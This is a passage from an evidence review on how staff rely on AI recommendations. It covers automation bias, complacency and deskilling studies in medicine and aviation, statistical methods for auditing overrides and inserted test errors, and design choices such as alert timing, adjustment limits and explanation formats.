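*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

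| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, and nearly all of the systems left the final decision to a person. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do with most recommendations, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average.

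Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Compared with following the AI every time, people's overrides therefore led to four more errors per 100 decisions on the reviews and 17 fewer on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

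Simple arithmetic adds to that effect. Suppose staff catch 80% of a system's errors and wrongly override 10% of its correct advice, in 1,000 decisions with two options each:

| | System right 70% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 240 of 300 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct advice overridden | 70 of 700 | 95 of 950 |
| Right decisions by system alone | 700 | 950 |
| Right decisions after overrides | 870 | 895 |

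The staff are equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both columns, but the better system gives them fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to override by mistake. At these rates, overrides stop helping once the system is right more than about 89% of the time. AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so a site that installs a current system is more likely to resemble the right-hand column than the experiments suggest. The site still has to measure how well its staff and its system each do alone, because the average over 106 experiments doesn't show which is better at its task.

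### A procedure for sorting overrides

A site can sort its overrides into three groups. An informative override improved the result, or would be expected to, because the person had information the system lacked or noticed that it had misread its data. A harmless override made no important difference to the result, and a harmful one made it worse.

1. Before looking at any results, decide how large a difference matters and how long to wait for the outcome. A furnace team might ignore anything that costs less than $200 within a day.
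2. Ask for the reason at the time of the override, as a fact that someone can check. "The supplier is discontinuing this part" is useful, whereas "looks wrong" is not. Most of the companies Fildes and Goodwin surveyed said they recorded reasons, but none of the four they observed did so effectively.
3. Set aside cases where the person did what the system recommended by another route, and check whether the rest served an aim the system ignores, such as spreading out the work.
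4. Where the outcome is visible either way, compare the two choices directly. Otherwise, use blinded reviewers and have them judge each case before and after they see the recorded reason.
5. Group similar cases by the type of decision, the size and direction of the change, and the reason given. A sensible override can turn out badly by chance, so the verdict on a group is more reliable than the verdict on one case.
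6. If a group remains doubtful and mistakes are cheap and reversible, honour a random half of its overrides and compare the results.

Some overrides will fit none of the groups, and the site should report how many instead of guessing where they belong. It should also add up the value of each group, because counts alone can mislead. Suppose a plant sorts 200 overrides and finds 20 informative, 130 harmless, 40 harmful and 10 unresolved. If each informative override saved $9,000 and each harmful one cost $1,500, the overrides saved the plant a net $120,000, even though harmful ones were twice as common as informative ones. If 30 of the 40 harmful overrides were changes of less than two degrees, the plant could ask operators not to make changes that small but leave them free to make large ones.

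## Detecting complacency and the acceptance of wrong advice

Classifying overrides does not capture the wrong recommendations that staff followed. If the override rate drops from 30% to 5% over a year, the system may have improved, staff may have learned which recommendations to trust, or they may have stopped checking them.

### Why people check less

Checking takes effort, and when a system is reliable, it seldom finds an error. Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to check a recommended dose. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the pharmacist finds an error for every 40 minutes of checking, on average. If one in 500 is wrong, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours of checking, which the pharmacist must fit around other work.

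People tend to check less as a system improves, which can cancel much of the improvement. Suppose an old system makes 500 errors in 10,000 recommendations and staff catch 80% of them, so 100 reach patients. Its replacement makes only 100 errors, but staff have relaxed and catch 20%, so 80 reach patients. The number of errors reaching patients has fallen by only 20%, even though the new system makes 80% fewer errors.

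A pharmacist who skims low-risk doses to spend longer on dangerous ones may be using the time well. Checking less becomes complacency when the likely harm from missed errors outweighs the time saved, so a site should decide which recommendations need a full check before it blames anyone for skipping one.

### Monitoring in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored other systems for faults. They also had to catch the faults that the software missed.

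*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 participants, describes the task in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a gauge had drifted and press a key. For half of the participants in one condition, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute period, and for the other half it always caught 9. In the other condition, it alternated between the two rates.

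After the first 40 minutes, participants whose software varied were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software stayed constant caught far fewer. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the varied group. In the 1993 paper, the difference between the conditions emerged after about 20 minutes.

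These results don't fully fit the idea that people check less because a system is reliable. Participants whose software caught only 9 of 16 faults had plenty of reason to watch the gauges, yet they did no better than those whose software caught 14. The researchers proposed that people form a view of a system early and keep it unless its behaviour changes. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Reliability here meant the share of faults the software detected, which ranged from 56% to 87.5%, close to the range for the sepsis models described earlier.

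The 1993 paper also found that when monitoring was their only task, people were very efficient at catching faults the software missed, however reliable the software was. A nurse with six patients, or an operator with several screens, is more like the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel.

A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise gave attention a central role in complacency and automation bias, which it treated as overlapping problems. It concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. Later experiments mostly support these conclusions, but some suggest that experience helps a good deal when people can see for themselves that the advice is wrong.

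### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next, which appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to give the radiologists confidence in the system, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

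| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Over the 40 test cases, these rates imply that inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who accepted every suggestion. The inexperienced group therefore lost more by rejecting good suggestions than they gained by catching bad ones.

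The experiment is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but a poor guide to how often it does so in a working department:

- There was no real AI system, and the suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases. Frequent errors could have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work. But no patient's care depended on the readings, which could have made them less careful.
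- Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the difference between 80% and 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45.
- A radiologist could reject the suggested category and choose another wrong one, so an incorrect rating doesn't always mean that the radiologist followed the suggestion.

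Experiments that include unaided readings avoid the second problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers judged the scan clear in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. With AI, the number of clear judgments fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

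People can also miss what the system fails to flag. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

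Senior radiology residents resisted wrong advice much better than junior residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty residents in Turkey read 15 invented case reports, each with an estimated cancer risk that was either sensible or deliberately wrong. Junior residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. For senior residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

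The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did far worse than these trainees when the advice was wrong, probably because the advice was harder for them to check. The residents read a written description of the findings, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the sensible ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so a senior resident could see that a 10% risk didn't match the report. Someone reading the image has to notice the abnormality first. A site therefore can't assume that experienced staff who catch errors on an easier task will also catch them on a harder one.

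Some of this deference has little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The effect may also be smaller in ordinary practice than in experiments. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in one study accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) from automated readings of heart traces. Even so, 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs.

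### Wrong advice from language models

A language model's recommendations can come with fluent explanations, which could make errors more persuasive. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

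Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). That difference is averaged over six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

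The course evidently didn't make these physicians immune, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group working without the model.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with errors in three. As a warning, half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. The physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

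The trial tested the two displays together, so it can't show which one helped. The benefit also depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may be better at detecting errors planted by researchers than errors that language models tend to share.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, studied errors that a model made by itself. Twenty-eight physicians at a Chinese hospital diagnosed five cases each, first unaided and then with a list of ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1. The lists helped less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to specialists. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve, and some even abandoned a correct first answer.

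### How much of the agreement would have happened anyway

Most of these experiments had no baseline, so they can't separate automation bias from mistakes that people would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) can separate them, because the system also ran in the comparison group, with its suggestions hidden from the physician. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses, which the physician saw in 140 consultations chosen at random.

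The assistant's suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 cases (56.9%) when they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when they couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have occurred even if physicians hadn't seen the suggestion.

After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the trial was too small to settle whether seeing the suggestions made physicians more likely to repeat the errors. Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though those in the comparison group couldn't look anything up. At least one of the researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

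### Whether experience teaches people that the system is wrong

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians often don't discover a system's faults by working with it, even when they see every patient's outcome. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and immediately saw the result. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

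Participants treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

The physicians' own treatment choices made the labels look right to any physician who counted recoveries. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. To find the error, physicians had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate.

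In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still treated 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero. They failed to notice that the labels were wrong and that the drug was useless.

These findings may not apply to a hospital, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and could sensibly have assumed that someone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been a fair response to so much uncertainty. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from another source, so they can't show that an AI label is more persuasive than, say, a printed guideline. But the ratings of the drug are harder to excuse, because the physicians had just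 seen 60 outcomes.

In the first experiment, neither physicians' general views on AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the treatment, so these attitudes did not help predict who would be misled.

### Loss of unaided skill

Someone who has relied on a system for months may do worse when it is switched off. The main clinical evidence for such deskilling comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. They examined colonoscopies that physicians at four centres in Poland performed without AI in the three months before AI came into routine use and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

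The 19 experienced physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The design leaves other explanations open. The researchers did not randomise anyone, and the two periods fell at different times of year. The patients may also have differed. If physicians used the AI mainly for patients likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Even if the decline is real, three months of data can't show whether it lasts. They also can't show whether physicians lost skill or just paid less attention without the prompts.

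Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured this effect. In one of the 1992 simulator experiments, people showed no significant loss when they returned to manual control, but they had used the automation for only ten minutes at a time.

Deskilling doesn't necessarily make an AI system harmful overall. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If AI adds 14.4 points when it is on, and deskilling subtracts 6 points when it is off, patients gain overall as long as physicians use AI in more than about 30% of examinations. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different hospitals with different starting rates. But a site that uses AI in every examination would see little harm from deskilling until the system failed, and then the harm would affect every patient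 at once.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "never-skilling" for a separate problem, in which people rely on AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. A before-and-after comparison can't detect this because there is no earlier skill to measure. A hospital would have to compare its trainees with those who trained before it introduced the system.

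### Inserting known errors

The most direct way to test whether staff catch wrong advice is to give them wrong advice deliberately. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A radiology department could add old scans with confirmed diagnoses to the day's work, attach wrong AI results to some of them, and have the software remove the radiologists' reports on all the old scans before they reach a patient's medical record.

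The planted errors must not be able to cause harm. A ward shouldn't attach false advice to a real patient, even if the software would block the resulting order, because a nurse might pass the advice on to a physician before the block takes effect. A plant can test furnace operators with wrong setpoints in a simulator. In a warehouse, an instruction to use a box that is obviously too small wastes only a few seconds, so a live test is acceptable.

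The inserted errors should resemble mistakes the system makes, which the site can collect from its silent run. If they are absurd, staff will catch nearly all of them and the site will learn nothing useful. Some should be omissions, such as an old scan of a confirmed cancer with the AI's mark removed. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of physicians' responses to advice, suggested using a library of chosen cases to show new users a system's strengths and weaknesses. A site could also draw its inserted errors from that library, as long as it doesn't test people on cases they have already seen.

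Staff should know that tests take place but not which cases are tests. The software should reveal each test as soon as the person has responded. Otherwise, staff may lose trust in the real system because of an error it didn't make. Knowing about the tests will probably make people more careful, so the catch rate applies to staff who expect to be tested and may fall if the site stops testing. The simulator results suggest that occasional failures could help keep people alert, but the participants were not doctors or plant operators.

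A site also needs many inserted errors for a precise result. If staff catch a proportion *p* of *n* inserted errors, the 95% margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If staff catch 20 of 40 errors, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 40) = 0.155, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 65%. The table assumes that staff catch half of the errors and that one case in every 100 is a test.

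| Inserted errors | 95% margin | Total cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15 points | 4,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 40,000 |

The margins of error are wider if a few people handle most of the cases. Forty inserted errors are enough to distinguish a team that catches nearly all of them from one that catches almost none, but a site needs about 80 in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

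Results for individuals are much less reliable. If ten people see four errors each, someone who normally catches 80% will still miss two or more about 18% of the time, so a manager who disciplined everyone with at least two misses would often punish careful staff. For the team, it helps to show some staff the same cases without advice, as the Spanish trial did. If they make the same mistakes, the cases are difficult and complacency may have little to do with it.

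### Agreement and time per case

Between tests, a site can use its ordinary records to work out the largest share of errors staff could be catching. If blinded reviewers find that 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong, and staff follow 99% of all recommendations, then staff catch at most one error in five, because they override only 1% of recommendations. A site can repeat this calculation every month without inserting errors.

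However, this check works in only one direction. Staff who follow 90% of the recommendations could be catching every error or none, so the site has to estimate over-reliance and under-reliance from the reviewed sample.

Time per case is easy to record but harder to interpret. RSNA reports that radiologists read faster over the course of the mammography experiment, which could reflect growing trust in the suggestions, familiarity with the software, or tiredness. In the eye-tracking study, readers spent 25 seconds on cases with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on those with four or more. They may have relaxed when the AI marked nothing, but examining four marks also takes time. In the Spanish trial, consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

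A falling average is therefore weak evidence of complacency. An answer that comes too quickly for the person to have checked anything is stronger evidence. If the images take ten seconds to load and a radiologist accepts the AI's result after four, the radiologist can't have looked at them. Comparing the time people spend on right and wrong advice also helps. Ung's students took more than twice as long when the diagnosis was wrong, even though many still failed to find the real fault. If staff spend the same time on both, they may not be noticing when the advice is wrong.

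### Periodic unaided work

To detect deskilling, a site has to measure how well people work without the system, starting before it introduces the advice. Sánchez recommends evaluating audits of this unaided work as a safety measure, but nobody has yet shown that they prevent harm.

Switching the system off for a day would give a clean measurement but deprive that day's patients of any benefit. Where the work allows it, the site can instead use the decisions people record before seeing the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a similar approach to supervision, in which trainees explain their reasoning before they look at the AI's. A physician performing a colonoscopy can't easily examine the patient twice, so the hospital could use recorded examinations with known findings.

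Small audits will miss moderate declines. With 200 unaided colonoscopies before the AI arrives and 200 afterwards, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 percentage points, so a 6-point fall like the one in Poland could easily be mistaken for chance. Detecting it reliably would take about 820 examinations in each period. Tests with recorded cases need fewer, because everyone can examine the same cases and each can contain something to find, but people may look more carefully at a test recording than at the last patient of the day.

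## Getting sound advice used

A site can lose as much when staff don't use good advice as when complacent staff accept wrong advice. At site A in the earlier example, staff whose first decision was wrong switched to the system's correct advice only 10% of the time. A project team can influence this rate through the timing of the advice, the freedom staff have to adjust it, the explanation that comes with it, and the way managers treat people who disagree. Most of these choices can also lead staff to follow more wrong advice. If staff follow more of both right and wrong advice, compliance has increased, but their decisions may not have improved.

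### Timing and interruptions

The comparison of packers with physicians suggested that people follow advice most easily before they have settled on a decision. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite similar evidence on diagnosis. Suggestions made physicians significantly more accurate when given before the physicians had formed a first hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards.

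Some alerts appear at the wrong moment because they are badly designed. At Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found a suicide risk alert that relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list, whatever the reason for admission. Nurses also could not act on the alert from within it. Another alert, meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital, appeared when outpatient clinic staff opened the record. The hospital has to change what triggers such alerts, because training staff to take them more seriously would not help.

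Alerts that interrupt people get more responses than alerts that appear at the side of the screen. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found this for reminders to help patients stop smoking. Postponing a pop-up saved staff no time, partly because it came back later, so the study suggests a longer gap between repeats or a limit of two or three per visit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that only interruptive alerts had support from randomised trials. The studies of passive alerts all had positive results, but none were randomised. The review also describes an alert that came close to blocking an order altogether and caused clinically important delays to treatment.

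An interruptive alert can make staff respond without making them think about the advice. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where ward staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts. That is less than five seconds per alert, enough to read a line of text and click but not to check a chart. Interruptions also draw attention to wrong advice as effectively as to right advice. They make most sense for recommendations that are usually correct and concern serious harm.

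A hospital can make room for some alerts by removing others. Xie and colleagues describe a programme in which nursing informatics staff systematically looked for alerts to retire or redesign, which reduced interruptions for nurses. That reduction is worthwhile in itself, but it doesn't show that nurses responded any better to the remaining alerts. To find out, a hospital would have to compare how often nurses followed correct and incorrect alerts before and after the change.

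### Silence when the model is unsure

COMPOSER withholds its alerts on unfamiliar cases, and a site can do the same with any system that gives a usable measure of its uncertainty.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and staff follow 90% of them whether they are right or wrong. They act on 90 errors. Suppose also that the system rates 150 of its recommendations as low-confidence, and 60 of those are wrong. If the software withholds all 150, staff see 850 recommendations with 40 errors among them, and act on 36 of those errors, even though they are no better at spotting errors than before.

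Staff have to decide the other 150 cases without advice. If they had always followed the advice in those cases, they would have been right 90 times, or 60% of the time. Withholding it is therefore better if they would be right more than 60% of the time unaided. A silent run can measure both the advice's accuracy and the staff's unaided accuracy in these cases.

Silence is also risky because people may take it as an all-clear, as the British breast-screening readers seem to have done. If the screen is blank both for healthy patients and for patients the model can't assess, people could make the same mistake, so the second case needs a message such as "unable to assess". The method also doesn't address the 40 errors in the example that the system made with confidence.

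### Letting people adjust the advice

A team also has to decide how much users can change a recommendation. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that letting people change an imperfect algorithm's forecasts slightly makes them much more willing to use it. In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could commit to a statistical model's forecasts or rely on their own, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

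Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. A second experiment with 816 people online tested how little freedom was enough:

| Adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
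| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People evidently wanted some control but didn't much mind how much. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied and had a higher opinion of the model. They were also more willing to use it again after learning how well they had done.

Participants who could adjust the model made smaller errors, but only because more of them used a model that forecast better than they did. Their adjustments did little to correct the model, since moving a forecast by 1.3 percentiles hardly matters when the typical error is 17.5. A furnace operator who is allowed to shift a setpoint by 10 degrees will probably be happier with the software, but can't correct a recommendation that is 200 degrees too high. A plant can allow small changes without asking for a reason,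 as long as operators can still reject the whole recommendation.

A company can also limit how many recommendations people change. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese company that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. Software calculated how much of each product to stock. The researchers randomly assigned workers to make no changes, to make as many as they liked, or to reduce the quantity of at most two products per machine.

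When workers could make unlimited changes to the recommendations, stock fell by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. With the limit, stock fell by 1.28% without reducing sales. Workers still achieved about two-thirds of the stock reduction because they saved their overrides for the products they knew most about. The limit therefore improved their judgement as well as their acceptance of the recommendations, and experienced workers gained the most. The same limit would be dangerous on a ward, where a nurse who has already rejected two bad recommendations must be free to reject a third.

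### Building workers' forecasts into the algorithm

Another way to give people influence is to draw on their knowledge before the system makes its recommendation. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi 2019, published in *Management Science* in 2021) reports a field experiment at a company with drinks vending machines in and around Tokyo. Each week, an algorithm chose which products each machine should offer, then used that week's sales to update its estimates. In simulations, the algorithm raised revenue.

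The advice didn't work in the field because, on average, workers didn't follow it, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers had a financial incentive to increase sales, but changing a machine's products takes effort, and they gave the extra work as their main reason for not complying (HKUST, 2022). The best performers were the most likely to ignore the advice.

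Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how well new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. This made workers somewhat more willing to follow the recommendations, and the best performers were now more likely than others to follow them.

Such a forecast can lose influence as sales data accumulate. Suppose a worker expects a new tea to sell 30 bottles a week, and the software gives that forecast the same weight as four weeks of sales data. If the tea sells 18 bottles a week for the first four weeks, the software's estimate is (4 × 30 + 4 × 18) ÷ 8 = 24 bottles a week. After 12 weeks at the same rate, it is 21. The worker's opinion has the most influence when there are few sales to go on, which is also when private information is most useful.

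Including workers' forecasts may have raised compliance by improving the advice, or by moving it closer to what workers already planned to do, as at Alibaba. Measuring how often workers' plans already matched the new recommendations would help to tell these apart. Kawaguchi also compared workers and machines, without randomising them, and found that workers followed the algorithm more where sales were volatile, but that including their forecasts helped less there. Workers avoided adopting its advice on the busiest machines, so a company that looked only at the share of machines where they followed it could overestimate how much of its revenue the algorithm affected.

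Explanations and training would not have removed the physical work. When staff say that advice takes too much effort to follow, a site can have the software prepare the order or the parts list, or have it recommend a change only when the gain justifies the work.

### Explanations

An explanation can help people check a recommendation, but it can also make a wrong one more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues compared three formats for AI advice with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed the same 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, a 2023 model, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

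| Format | AI's diagnosis right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 | 81%–90% | 25%–31% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 75%–88% | 63%–80% | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step by step | 16 of 20 | 91%–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The figures for the list refer to its first diagnosis, and the ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw a list were more than twice as likely as the others to repeat a wrong diagnosis. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one appeared further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make a list look complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses.

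They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice errors, but the table supports this only when that format is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with detailed reasoning as with almost none. They also followed a right diagnosis 94% of the time when the reasoning behind it was wrong, and 91% of the time when the reasoning was right. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, they should have followed it less often when the reasoning was wrong.

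Part of the gain came from better advice, because the model was right more often when asked to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the model's accuracy. But the advantage disappeared in the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists given the list scored 96%, and those given step-by-step reasoning scored 94%. The rates for wrong advice are also based on only four to seven cases per format.

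The experiment is therefore better evidence against lists than for long explanations. The case against lists may also weaken as models improve, because a list does little harm if its first entry is nearly always right. Radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by asking staff which they liked would have missed the difference.

Other studies of explanations also have mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, including in incorrect recommendations, which can make their decisions worse. Heatmaps helped Siemens workers, but not radiologists, to tell right advice from wrong, perhaps because a missing component is easier to see than a lung lesion. An explanation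 is most likely to help people decide when to rely on advice if it directs them to evidence they can judge for themselves, such as a laboratory result or a sensor reading. A fluent explanation without such evidence may only make people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it is correct.

### Judgement before advice

People who see a recommendation before making their own judgement tend to move towards it. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast before making their own ended up 8 percentiles from it on average, compared with 19 for those who didn't see it. Seeing the forecast made people more accurate because the model was better than they were, but a worse model would have made them less accurate.

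Asking people for their judgement before showing them the AI's should reduce copying, and it leaves a record of what they would have done alone. Radiologists call this a double read when they interpret a scan once without AI and again with it. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* theorize that it would reduce automation bias and improve accuracy but take more time. Committing to an answer first doesn't always stop people from abandoning it, as the Chinese study of rare blood diseases showed.

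Asking users to decide first also conflicts with evidence suggesting that advice helps most before a physician has formed a hypothesis. If the system is much more accurate than its users, deciding first may protect a few correct judgements and entrench many wrong ones. An independent first judgement is worth more when the system and its users are about equally accurate or make different kinds of mistake. A site can estimate this trade-off from RAIR and RSR, the two reliance ratios defined earlier.

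In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) used a workflow that would limit the extra time. Physicians diagnosed a case, saw the AI's conclusion, and made a second decision only if the two disagreed. If a radiologist reads 60 scans a day and a second look takes one minute, looking again at every scan takes an hour. Looking again only at disagreements takes about ten minutes if the radiologist and the AI agree as often as HemaGuide and the tumour board did (83%). This workflow misses any error that both of them make, so it needs an occasional review of cases where they agreed.

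### Feedback and targets

Once a system is running, an organisation can show its users how they are doing. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examined this at Zara, where software recommended prices during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, the software had raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. In the winter 2010 campaign, managers followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries.

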